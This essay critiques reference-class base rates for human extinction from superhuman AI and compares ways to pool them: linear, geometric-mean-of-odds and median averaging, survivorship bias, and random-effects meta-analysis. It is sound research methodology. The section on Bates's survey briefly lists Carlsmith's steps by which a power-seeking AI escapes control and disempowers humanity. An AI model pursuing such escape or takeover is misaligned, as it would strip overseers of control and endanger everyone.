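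The dataset appears to list some probabilities for a century as yearly ones. Freitas-Groff gives a yearly probability of 6.67 × 10⁻⁹ that an asteroid more than 10 km wide will hit Earth in the current century, and says that 0.08% of asteroids are that large. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give a 1 in 120,000 chance of an impact by any asteroid over 1 km wide during the whole century. Taking 0.08% of that gives 6.67 × 10⁻⁹, so his yearly figure is the probability for the century. His rates for exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts seem to have the same problem. They imply an event every few million years, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report one every 250 to 500 million years.

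Five of the 16 entries appear to be 100 times too high for this reason. If all 16 had equal weight, correcting them would lower the geometric mean by about 0.6 units of log-odds (two units times 5/16). The five-class table keeps the published figure.

The formula also assumes a constant rate, which is wrong for product defects. Their 10-year and 50-year estimates are both 0.0645%, but a constant rate that gave 0.0645% over 10 years would give 0.32% over 50, about five times the actual estimate. Superhuman AI might also be most dangerous early on, before people understand its faults, or become more dangerous as it gains resources. If the rate changes, r can be its average over the period, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that survival depends only on that average.

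When the yearly rate is uncertain, averaging the possible rates before converting them to a longer period causes a less obvious error. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is harmless and an even chance that it carries a 10% risk of extinction every year. The average risk is 5% a year, which the formula converts to 92% over 50 years. The correct answer is just under 50%, because in half the cases AI is harmless however long we wait. Converting each possible rate first and averaging afterwards avoids the error. The order hardly matters for rates as small as those for known threats, but it matters a great deal if the yearly risk could be several per cent.

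### Whether superhuman AI exists

Freitas-Groff's headline means of 0.03% and 4% are for extinction by 2070, but he takes them from 50-year rates that start when superhuman AI arrives. If it arrives in 2040, only 30 of those years fall before 2070. If it has not arrived by then, it cannot have killed anyone. The correct calculation is:

P(extinction by 2070) = P(AI arrives by 2070) × P(extinction by 2070 | AI arrives by 2070)

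If the chance of arrival is 60% (an invented figure), this lowers the log-odds by at least 0.2 units, which is small compared with the 3.9-unit gap between the highest and lowest classes.

The same issue matters much more for known threats. Their yearly rates are low partly because no giant asteroid arrives in most years, whereas our target is the risk once the AI has arrived. Freitas-Groff also calculated the risk per event, which is the chance of extinction once an attack or an impact happens. The geometric mean of these risks is 0.0237%, 65 times the 50-year figure. Using it would reduce the ratio between the highest and lowest estimates across the five classes from 7,600 to about 120 (from 3.9 units to 2.1).

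This per-event figure covers only bioweapons and asteroids, with two entries for each. Leaving out the other twelve entries explains little of the difference, because the 50-year geometric mean for the same four entries, with the asteroid rates corrected, is about 0.0003%, close to the published figure for the whole class. Almost all of the difference comes from assuming that the event has happened.

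Whether to make this correction depends on when one expects the danger from AI to come. Most of it may come when superhuman AI first arrives, as with an asteroid impact, or it may persist, as with the invention of biotechnology, which made attacks possible in every later year without making one certain. Freitas-Groff suggests relying more on the per-event figure the more one expects the risk to come early.

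The estimates for the class of current AI systems depend on a different condition, because their data cover systems from 1982 to 2022, none of which was superhuman. These estimates also contradict each other, putting the risk at 0.139% over 50 years but at less than one in a billion over the lifetime of an AI invention. Freitas-Groff calls this basically a fluke of how the curves fit.

### Central estimates and upper bounds

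An upper bound is a claim that the risk is at most some number, so averaging it with central estimates will usually make the result too high. For example, *Homo sapiens* has survived for 200,000 years. If every yearly extinction rate was equally plausible beforehand, the average estimate after t years of survival is 1/t, or 1 in 200,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000 from the same record. The second bound is about 14 times the central estimate, and the difference comes only from how certain the researchers wanted to be.

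Freitas-Groff's collection includes both types. His figure for a collapse of the vacuum of space is an upper bound, and his estimates from past inventions may be too.

Even if every estimate had the same estimand and status, different methods would still give different results. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, compared the methods behind 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied three methods to bioweapons alone. One was an informal survey at a 2008 conference, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, or about 0.02% a year. Another used published risk assessments of experiments on dangerous pathogens, and its lowest result was 1.6 in 100 million a year. These two figures estimate roughly the same risk, yet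 they are 4.1 orders of magnitude apart, slightly more than the whole range of the five-class table.

### One fossil record, nine rates

Nine of the 17 rates in the species class come from a single episode, the prehistoric loss of megafauna. Five come from current threats to mammals and three from invasive species.

Freitas-Groff measured the megafauna losses in three ways and divided each result by the number of species or genera in each of three groups (humans, apes and primates). The species counts are 1, 8 and 450, so the choice of group alone can change the probability by a factor of 450.

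Averaging the results still amounts to choosing a group size. The geometric mean of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% is about 3.3%, the same as dividing 50% by 15. The arithmetic mean is about 19%, the same as dividing 50% by 2.7. There is no reason to think that 15 or 2.7 is the right number of intelligent species.

Treating the nine rates as separate studies would also make the evidence look far stronger than it is. The average of nine independent studies has a third of the error of one study. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, n studies are worth only

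n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, nine studies are worth 1.1. The errors here are probably at least that closely related. If palaeontologists lowered the share of megafauna species lost from 50% to 40%, all three rates based on it would fall by a fifth. Giving repeated rates less weight, as Freitas-Groff does, improves the average, but an analyst who uses the number of rates to calculate a margin of error would still get one that is much too narrow.

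These nine rates leave out some real variation in the fossil record. Freitas-Groff notes that humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Separate rates for each continent would be more informative about the risk from a sudden arrival than one global rate divided by the number of primates.

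The product class has a similar problem. Five of its 15 rates are recall or safety-problem rates divided by a million, because Freitas-Groff assumes that such a product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing its user. Most of the very wide range in that class comes from this assumption.

### Nobody could record a past human extinction

The survivorship bias that could distort the bounds on natural extinction may affect other base rates too. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this bias makes observed frequencies too low for catastrophes that destroy their observers. Suppose a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Each period then has a 50% chance of no eruption and a 5% chance of an eruption that humans survive. Survivors looking back will find eruptions in about one in eleven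 periods (0.05/0.55), so the true rate is about 5.5 times the rate they observe.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The calculation starts from a known eruption rate, whereas in practice we know the record and want to find the rate. Let p be the eruption rate and q the chance of surviving an eruption. The probability of surviving n periods with k eruptions is proportional to

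p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k

The last term does not depend on p, so it cannot make one eruption rate more plausible than another. The value of p that best fits the record is k/n, the frequency that survivors see. Long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, and this cancels out the bias. For example, the chance of surviving 100 periods is about 1 in 10²⁶ at a 50% eruption rate, but about 1 in 5,000 at a rate of one in eleven.

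Thomas makes the same objection to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, whose correction for survivorship bias assumes that humans lived long enough to study their past. This leaves out the evidence their survival provides. When Thomas includes it, the bias disappears, even if science always takes a fixed time to appear. He acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how to reason when one's own existence depends on the outcome, but his argument is persuasive. If he is wrong, the correction is still less than a factor of two in the model where science appears by chance at a constant rate.

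Selection effects don't bias counts of mammoth extinctions or car recalls, because people survive these events and can count them. For this reason, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their bounds on the human extinction rate against the rates for other species. Fossil mammals died out at a rate of at most about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which is consistent with those bounds.

Survivorship bias also has less effect on estimates for recent human-made dangers, as Freitas-Groff points out for nuclear weapons and synthetic biology. Suppose a danger has existed for 80 years and carries a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. Humans would survive in 92% of possible histories, so only 8% would have no one left to observe them. If the danger had existed for 200,000 years, almost none would have survivors. But surviving for only 80 years is weak evidence that the danger is small.

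### The five classes with their assumptions

The table below lists the assumptions needed to read each published estimate as the probability of human extinction within 50 years of superhuman AI. The last column combines Freitas-Groff's views on bias with the problems above.

| Reference class | 50-year estimate | What one must assume | Probable bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | 0.000365% | Superhuman AI is as dangerous as a typical known threat, and its existence makes a disaster possible without starting one. If its arrival is like an impact or an attack, 0.0237% fits better. | Too low, because AI could pursue goals. Loose definitions and the apparent period error push the other way. |
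| Newly capable species | 0.524% | Humanity's chances are those of a typical animal species facing a new competitor, the averages pick the right group of intelligent species, and there is an even chance that AI acts on a computational timescale. | Unclear. Freitas-Groff leans towards too low, but human control over AI's design could make it too high. |
| Current AI systems | 0.139% | Superhuman AI causes deaths in the same pattern as systems from 1982 to 2022, and a curve fitted to a few dozen fatal incidents at most holds up to eight billion deaths. | Too low if the curve is right, because future systems will be more capable. If the curve is wrong, the direction is unknown. |
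| Product defects | 0.0645% | An AI failure that kills everyone is as likely as an average of recalls and deaths of individual users. | Unclear. Recall rates are probably too high, and rates of individual deaths may be too low. |
| Previous technologies | 2.78% | Superhuman AI is a typical threatening invention, and the Jeffreys prior is a reasonable starting point. | Too high, because it ignores other evidence that extinction is rare. |

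## What do simple averages give, and why do they disagree?

An analyst who accepts all of those assumptions still has to combine five numbers into one. The obvious method is to average them, but three common kinds of average, with equal weights, give extinction probabilities of about 0.70%, 0.14% and 0.087%.

### Three averages of the same five numbers

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities. If pᵢ is the estimate from class i and wᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1, the pool is

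w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

For the five-class table each weight is 1/5, which gives

(0.000365% + 0.524% + 0.139% + 0.0645% + 2.78%) / 5 = 0.70%

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) calls this the prevalent way to combine several probabilistic forecasts.

The median is the middle number when the estimates stand in order of size. Here it is 0.139%, the estimate for current AI systems.

The geometric mean of odds is an average on the log-odds scale:

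1. The log-odds of the five estimates are −5.44, −2.28, −2.86, −3.19 and −1.54.
2. Their average is −15.31/5 = −3.06.
3. Odds of 10^(−3.06) are about 0.00087 to 1, which is a probability of 0.087%.

Statisticians call the general method logarithmic pooling. These results illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the risk.

The linear pool of the five-class table is eight times the geometric mean of odds. Freitas-Groff's own overall averages, 3.75% and 0.032%, differ by a factor of 116. His gap is wider partly because he also used both arithmetic and geometric averages within each class. The table contains only his geometric means, so a linear pool of it is arithmetic only between classes. His weights widen the gap further.

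| Averages within classes | Weights on classes | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric for both columns | Equal | 0.70% | 0.087% | 8 |
| Arithmetic for the linear pool, geometric for the other | Equal | 2.60% | 0.087% | 30 |
| As in the row above | Freitas-Groff's | 3.75% | 0.032% | 116 |

### Why the averages react to different numbers

When rates differ by orders of magnitude, their arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the largest ones. The arithmetic means of Freitas-Groff's classes are 6.69% for species, 3.94% for past technologies, 2.29% for product defects, 0.0718% for current AI systems and 0.00539% for known threats. The top three supply 99.4% of the sum. With his weights, species alone supply about 96% of the overall 3.75%. If the 17 species rates count equally and are not adjusted for timescale, three-quarters of their sum comes from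 the three measures of how many large animals died out after humans arrived. His headline figure of 4% therefore depends mostly on those extinctions.

A geometric mean depends on ratios, so dividing any one of five small estimates by ten lowers the result by a factor of about 1.6. The table below shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

| Change to the five-class table | Linear pool | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
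|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70% | 0.139% | 0.087% |
| Known threats ten times lower | 0.70% | 0.139% | 0.055% |
| Past technologies ten times lower | 0.20% | 0.139% | 0.055% |
| Known threats at their per-event rate, 0.0237% | 0.71% | 0.139% | 0.20% |
| Current AI systems at their arithmetic mean, 0.0718% | 0.69% | 0.0718% | 0.076% |

Whether AI's arrival is compared to the existence of asteroids or to an asteroid impact barely affects the linear pool, but it changes the geometric mean by more than a factor of two. Past technologies supply 79% of the linear pool, and their estimate is high mainly because it rests on so little data. Suppose the analyst adds a sixth class containing a single past event, which did not cause extinction. The Jeffreys formula gives this class a rate of 0.5/2, or 25%. Because the classes are weighted equally, this estimate from one case counts as much as one from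 thousands. Adding the harmless event therefore raises the linear pool almost sevenfold, from 0.70% to 4.8%. The geometric mean also rises, to 0.23%.

The median is much more stable in one way, because it must stay between its two neighbouring values, 0.0645% and 0.524%, whatever happens to the estimate for current AI systems. But it doesn't depend on how far away the other estimates are, so the highest could be 2.78% or 90% without changing it. The median also falls on the class that Freitas-Groff considers the least informative, and using that class's arithmetic mean instead of its geometric mean cuts the median in half.

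### Zeros and winsorising

A geometric mean is zero if any entry is zero, however high the others are, and an extremely small entry has nearly the same effect. Freitas-Groff's 16 known threats include a collapse of the vacuum of space, with a yearly risk of 10⁻⁶⁶⁰. Taken at face value, that figure contributes −660/16 to the average logarithm of the 16 risks and lowers their unweighted geometric mean by almost 41 powers of ten. A calculation in particle physics should not change an estimate of AI risk that much.

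His remedy is winsorising, which replaces each zero with the next lowest value in the class and each probability of 1 with the next highest. If the vacuum entry becomes 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, the next lowest risk on the list, the unweighted mean is 2.0 × 10⁻⁸, which looks sensible.

But the replacement value, 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, comes from an unrelated row. It is the yearly chance that a disturbance of the planets' orbits leaves the Earth frozen, boiled or in collision with another planet. If Freitas-Groff had left that risk out as too remote to matter, the vacuum entry would have taken the supervolcano value of 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the mean would have been 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, more than six times as high.

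The effect is larger for current AI systems, where winsorising replaced nine zeros with about 2.3 in 100,000 a year. An analyst could just as reasonably treat "zero" as one in a billion a year, since the incident data don't support one value over the other. With equal weights, the 50-year estimate would then fall from 0.139% to about 0.00007%, which is below the estimate for known threats. The geometric mean of all five classes would fall from 0.087% to 0.019%.

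Some of the zeros in the species class are approximations that come from the biological timescale, and Freitas-Groff says that an exact zero is probably unrealistic. Replacing them with an explicit small number and a reason for it would be better than borrowing a value from another row, because readers could then dispute the choice.

### The case for averaging log-odds

Freitas-Groff uses the geometric mean of odds and cites Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher who recommended it as the default in 2021. Sevilla's case rests partly on a 2014 study by Satopää and colleagues, which compared several rules on forecasts that about 1,300 people made on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. A reader of Sevilla's argument then checked about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found the same order, but with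 small margins. The Brier score, an average squared error in which lower is better, was 0.116 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean.

Sevilla also argues that the arithmetic mean throws away information from extreme forecasts. Suppose one forecaster says 10% and a better-informed one says 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it stays there if the second forecaster says 0.01% instead. The geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. That drop seems right if the second forecaster has good reasons for such a low number, but then that forecaster should get more weight under either rule.

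The theoretical argument is that the geometric mean of odds is externally Bayesian, meaning that it makes no difference whether people pool their probabilities before or after they update on shared evidence. Suppose new evidence is 100 times likelier if AI is going to cause extinction than if it is not. Applying it to each of the five estimates adds two units of log-odds to every one of them, so it also adds two units to their average, and the result is 8.0% in either order. The linear pool gives different answers:

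- Pooling first gives 0.70%, and updating that gives 41%.
- Updating each estimate first and then averaging gives 25%.

This discrepancy disappears if the weights represent the probability that each class is the right guide to AI. Evidence that points towards extinction then also supports the classes with higher estimates of extinction. The weight on past technologies should rise from 20% to 44%, which makes the new weighted average 41%, the same result as pooling first. The answer of 25% comes from updating the estimates without updating the weights.

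### The case for averaging probabilities

The linear pool has its own formal advantage. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, discuss two requirements for a pooling rule. The pooled probability of an event should depend only on the individual probabilities of that event, and if everyone holds the same opinions, the pool should keep them. With more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that meet both requirements. For example, adding a question about hail can't change a linear pool's probability of snow.

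*Average probabilities, not log odds* shows how the geometric mean of odds can fail. In its example, exactly one of three events, A, B and C, will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, the pooled probability of each event should be a third, but the geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%. If the analyst rescales the probabilities to 100%, A's probability depends on which events are included. It is 32.5% if the analyst asks only about A and 33.3% if the analyst also asks about B and C. Similarly, the pooled probability of extinction from AI could change merely because someone also asked about takeover.

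The linear pool has a restriction too. Dietrich and List point out that its weights generally have to be the same for every event, or the pooled probabilities may not add up. So an analyst who trusts the species class on extinction but the record of governments on takeover cannot simply use different weights for the two events.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* also makes a practical argument. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so one unreliable source among many can move their arithmetic mean only a little, whereas log-odds have no limits, so one absurdly confident source can move their average by any amount. One reader objected with the example of a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, a tenth says 1 in 10, and the arithmetic mean of about 1 in 100 makes a ticket look worth buying. Another reader replied with a case in which the tenth person is right.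 Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence, and only the tenth has checked a database and found the sequence in every known variant of the Covid virus. The ten estimates are the same in both examples, so no formula that uses only these numbers can get both right.

### Rules for people who disagree about one event

Both sides of this argument assume that there are several forecasts of one event. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986), a standard review of the field, describes the problem as combining expert opinions about a quantity of interest. *Opinion Pooling*, a more recent survey, also starts from a group whose members disagree. An expert who says 10% has considered the question and tried to answer it, whereas the extinction of the mammoths becomes an estimate of AI risk only when an analyst treats it as one.

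The evidence from forecasting tournaments does not transfer easily to reference classes. The best rule in the 2014 comparison took the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds and then raised it to a power greater than one. This second step, called extremising, corrects for the excessive caution that forecasters tend to show because each has only part of the available information. With a power of 1.5, extremising would lower the five-class table's pooled estimate from 0.087% to 0.0026%. This adjustment is unjustified, because a car recall rate is not a forecast distorted by excessive caution, and there is no set of resolved questions on which to tune the power.

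Even for real forecasters, the right rule depends on what each of them knows. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in which a jack, a queen and a king are dealt to players A, B and C, one card each, and the highest card wins. A and B each privately give the chance that C will win, and both say 50%. Anyone holding the king would have said 0%, so C must have it and is certain to win, yet any average of the two forecasts is 50%.

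Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be defended as a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but not as the best way to use its evidence. For using evidence, they favour geometric pooling when people share the same information, and multiplying the probabilities together (with suitable rescaling) when each person has private information. Base rates fit neither purpose well, because they are not opinions with a claim to fair representation or separate pieces of evidence about one underlying rate.

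The reference classes most resemble a set of rival models. In one, superhuman AI behaves like a newly arrived species, and in another it behaves like a typical invention. Sevilla's *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* makes an exception for this situation, recommending the arithmetic mean when the numbers come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions. On that reading, Freitas-Groff followed Sevilla's default where the exception fits better. The linear pool then has a clear meaning, as it did for J. Doe's two age groups, and its weights are the analyst's confidence in each class. The same reasoning requires arithmetic means within each class. With equal weights, this gives 2.60% rather than 0.70%, though the result still counts car recalls as equivalent to extinctions.

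### Do means mislead?

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which Bates wrote for a forecasting contest in 2022, makes the strongest claim against arithmetic means in AI forecasting. It concerns people's judgements rather than base rates, but the statistical problem is the same. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk how likely they thought six steps were, all of which must happen for an AI to escape control and cause an existential catastrophe. The steps come from a model by Joe Carlsmith and include safe AI being harder to build than unsafe AI and a power-seeking AI being able to disempower humanity. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. When Bates asked directly for the probability of catastrophe, the average was 23.2%.

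Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer separately for each of the six steps, then multiplied the six numbers. The geometric mean of odds across the simulations was 1.6%. Slightly more than half gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave 50% or more. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that the mean is misleading when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

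The simulated risks cluster near zero because each is a product of probabilities. One low answer can make the product very small, and high answers can't offset it because no probability exceeds 100%. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, even if the sixth step is certain.

Bates took the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, which asks why we see no sign of alien civilisations. The usual approach multiplies best guesses for a series of factors, such as how often life begins on a suitable planet, and gets a large expected number of civilisations. The paper instead uses the full range of uncertainty about each factor and finds that seeing no sign of them is not surprising. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this with a God who flips a coin and makes ten billion civilisations if it lands heads and none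 if it lands tails. The mean is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that there are none.

The mean misleads in the Fermi case because it averages a count, when the question was whether the count is zero. The probability of zero is also found by taking an arithmetic mean, but of probabilities (half of 100% plus half of 0% is 50%). Each result in Bates's simulations is already a probability, so the corresponding answer is their arithmetic mean, about 9.6%. Ord himself has defended the arithmetic mean for decisions that depend on expected value.

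If a coin flip decides whether a machine has a 20% or a 0.02% chance of exploding, the overall chance of an explosion is 10%, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives 0.7%. An insurer who set premiums using 0.7% would on average pay out about fourteen times what it collected.

If the answers to the six steps are independent, allowing for uncertainty does not in itself reduce the mean, because the mean of the products equals the product of the means. The starting figure of 18.7% was higher than 9.6% only because Bates had averaged the answers to each step with the geometric mean of odds, which is higher than the arithmetic mean for probabilities close to 100%. The rest of the fall, from 9.6% to 1.6%, comes from using the geometric mean of odds again at the end.

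The independence assumption is also doubtful. A person who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about others, and drawing each step from a different person removes that correlation. Suppose one respondent says 10% for all six steps and another says 99%. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. Drawing each step at random from either respondent lowers the mean to 2.6%. In reply to this criticism, Bates calculated the result with each respondent's answers kept together.

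| Treatment of the survey answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled between respondents | about 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | about 17.3% | about 2.3% |

The choice of mean matters far more than the shuffling. Bates considers that choice less important than the shape of the distribution, and recommends spending more on research that could tell us whether the risk is high or low. That advice is sound regardless of the 1.6% figure, because if half the possibilities are nearly harmless and a few are terrible, finding out which kind we face is very valuable.

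The five-class table has a similar shape, with four of its five estimates below the linear pool of 0.70%. If each class is equally likely to be the right guide, the risk is probably below 0.70%, but 0.70% is still the right figure for calculating expected losses. With eight billion people alive, that is 56 million expected deaths. The median would give 11 million and the geometric mean of odds 7 million, so a government that used either to set its prevention budget would spend too little.

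## What does random-effects pooling add?

The equal-weight averages do not account for differences in how well each class was measured, and they have no margin of error. Meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to combine the results of separate trials, addresses both problems. It gives more weight to precise estimates, and its random-effects form also estimates how much the true values differ between studies.

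A random-effects analysis of the five-class table gives a pooled extinction probability of 0.087%, the same as the geometric mean of odds, but it also gives two 95% ranges. The range for the centre of the population that these classes come from is 0.0013% to 5.5%. The range for the true rate of a sixth class from that population is 0.000003% to 96%. Like the earlier averages, these figures illustrate the method and are not estimates of the risk.

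### One true rate or several

Let yᵢ be the estimate from class i, in log-odds, and let θᵢ be the true value for that class, which we would know if we had unlimited data on it. The estimate misses the true value by some error:

yᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ

The standard error σᵢ is the typical size of eᵢ, or the within-class error.

The common-effect model assumes every θᵢ is the same number. Any gap between two estimates is then error, and more data would close it. Two surveys of American pet ownership fit this model if they define "pet" and "household" the same way.

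The random-effects model lets the true values differ. It assumes that they come from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation τ:

θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²)

Here τ is the between-class standard deviation. When τ is 1, a class one standard deviation above the average has ten times the average odds. When τ is 0, every class has the same true rate and the model becomes the common-effect model.

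The same pooled number means different things under fixed-effect and random-effects models. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* (Riley, Higgins and Deeks, 2011) compares two invented sets of ten trials of a blood pressure drug. Both sets give a pooled effect of −0.33 on a standardised scale (negative numbers mean lower blood pressure), with a 95% confidence interval of −0.48 to −0.18. In one set the trials differ only by chance, so −0.33 is the best estimate of the drug's effect in every setting. In the other the effect really varies, so −0.33 is only an average, and in some settings the drug may do nothing. Riley, Higgins and Deeks also checked 44 reviews of medical evidence that reported a random-effects analysis, and none correctly interpreted the result as an average of differing effects.

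The common-effect model is wrong for reference classes, because their true rates differ. Some statisticians prefer a third option, the fixed-effects model (with a plural "s"), which accepts that the true values differ but makes no assumption about how they are distributed. It estimates the average of the studies at hand. *Fixed-effects model* (2020) describes it in its subtitle as the most convincing model for a meta-analysis with few studies. It would summarise the five classes well, but superhuman AI is not one of them, so an analyst who wants to use these classes to learn about AI has to assume something about how rates vary from class to class.

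### Precise classes lose their influence

Both models calculate a weighted average, Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ. They differ in the weights:

- common-effect: wᵢ = 1/σᵢ²
- random-effects: wᵢ = 1/(σᵢ² + τ²)

Common-effect weights can be very unequal because halving a study's standard error quadruples its weight. Random-effects pooling adds τ² to every denominator, which makes the weights more similar. *On the physical interpretation of a meta-analysis in the presence of heterogeneity* (2015) points out that large studies lose the most weight.

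Freitas-Groff did not publish standard errors for his classes, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the estimate for known threats has a standard error of a factor of 1.5 (σ = log₁₀ 1.5 ≈ 0.18), so it has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, and the other four estimates each have a standard error of a factor of 10 (σ = 1).

| τ | Weight on known threats | Pooled probability |
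|---|---|---|
| 0 (common-effect) | 89% | 0.0008% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 0.009% |
| 1 | 33% | 0.037% |
| 1.5 | 26% | 0.057% |
| 3 | 22% | 0.077% |
| Very large | 20% | 0.087% |

The pooled probability rises about a hundredfold down the table, although the five estimates and their errors stay the same. A precise estimate of the risk from asteroids and volcanoes is strong evidence about AI only if all the classes share one rate. If their rates differ widely, that estimate describes just one class out of five and should get little more than a fifth of the weight. Better data on any of the five would then hardly change the result.

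Equal weights also give poorly measured classes more influence than a common-effect model would. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) warn that this worsens the effect of any bias in small studies, in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook for reviewers published by Cochrane, the medical evidence network. The class of previous technologies has this problem, because the shortage of data that makes its estimate imprecise also biases it upward.

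### Estimating τ

The analyst has to estimate τ from how widely the estimates are scattered. The usual starting point is Cochran's Q, which adds up the squared distances from the common-effect average ȳ, using the common-effect weights:

Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

If k classes all had the same true rate, Q would be about k − 1 on average. Anything above that suggests real differences. The DerSimonian–Laird method, which medical researchers have used more than any other, converts the excess into an estimate of τ²:

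τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ)

If this is negative, the estimate is set at zero.

To apply it to the five-class table, suppose that every class has a standard error of a factor of 3.

1. The standard error is log₁₀ 3 = 0.477, so each weight is 1/0.477² = 4.39.
2. The distances from the average of −3.06 are −2.38, 0.78, 0.20, −0.13 and 1.52. Their squares add up to 8.62.
3. Q is 4.39 × 8.62 = 37.9, compared with the 4 we would expect from error alone.
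4. The denominator is 21.96 − 4.39 = 17.57, so τ² is 33.9/17.57 = 1.93 and τ is 1.39.

A standard error of a factor of 3 is a guess, and we can't replace it with the range between the lowest and highest rates in each class because those rates often measure different things. But we can calculate the error in one case. If nine categories of threatening inventions have caused no extinctions, the Jeffreys prior gives a Beta(0.5, 9.5) distribution. Its central 95% interval is about 0.005% to 24%, and its standard deviation in base-10 log-odds is 0.98, a factor of more than nine. Some within-class errors may therefore be much larger than a factor of 3.

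There are better estimators than DerSimonian–Laird. In *How to Interpret Heterogeneity in Meta-Analysis*, a tutorial for clinicians, Arredondo Montero (2026) warns that DerSimonian–Laird can underestimate τ² when there are few studies or the true values differ a lot. The Paule–Mandel method adjusts τ² until the squared distances, weighted by 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), add up to k − 1. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) finds the τ² that best explains the scatter, while allowing for the average having been estimated from the same data. Deeks and colleagues report that several simulation studies favoured Paule–Mandel and that a later, more comprehensive one favoured REML, although no method is best everywhere. Cochrane's software now uses REML by default.

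The three methods agree when all the classes have the same standard error, as in the example above. With the unequal errors from the weights table, DerSimonian–Laird gives a τ of 1.97 and Paule–Mandel gives 1.35. The pooled probability changes less, from 0.067% to 0.052%. In Cochrane reviews too, the choice of method can change the estimate of τ² substantially but seldom changes the average much.

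### The average class and the next class

The simplest way to calculate the two ranges is to ignore within-class error and treat the whole spread of the five estimates as real differences between classes. The estimate of τ is then the standard deviation of the five estimates.

1. The mean of the five log-odds is −3.06 and their standard deviation is √(8.62/4) = 1.47.
2. The standard error of the mean is 1.47/√5 = 0.66.
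3. A 95% interval needs a multiplier of 2.78, from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of classes). With a very large number of classes it would be 1.96.
4. The confidence interval is −3.06 ± 2.78 × 0.66, or −4.88 to −1.24. As probabilities, that is 0.0013% to 5.5%.
5. The prediction interval also has to include the spread between classes, so it uses √(1.47² + 0.66²) = 1.61. It is −3.06 ± 2.78 × 1.61, or −7.53 to 1.40, which converts to 0.000003% to 96%.

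The confidence interval describes how well we know μ, the centre of the population of classes, while the prediction interval describes where the true rate of one new class from that population is likely to be. If we had 500 classes with the same mean and standard deviation, the confidence interval would shrink to between 0.065% and 0.12%. The prediction interval would still run from 0.0001% to 40%, because the classes would differ from each other just as much.

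The prediction interval is the relevant one for AI. The confidence interval would be the right range only if superhuman AI were sure to behave like the average class, and nobody has given a reason to think so. Reporting "0.087%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0013% to 5.5%" would make readers think that history almost rules out a risk of 20%. The prediction interval includes 20% and extends down to about 1 in 34 million, so it rules out almost nothing.

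These results depend on some technical choices. The older way to calculate a confidence interval uses a multiplier of 1.96 however few studies there are, and it would give 0.0045% to 1.7%. The wider interval above uses the Hartung–Knapp correction, which takes its multiplier from the t-distribution and calculates the squared standard error from the observed scatter:

Σwᵢ(yᵢ − μ̂)² / ((k − 1)Σwᵢ)

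Here μ̂ is the pooled average and the weights are the random-effects weights. With equal weights, the formula reduces to the squared standard deviation divided by k, as in step 2. The correction can make the interval too wide when there are very few studies, since the multiplier is 12.71 with only two. It can also make the interval too narrow when the estimate of τ is zero.

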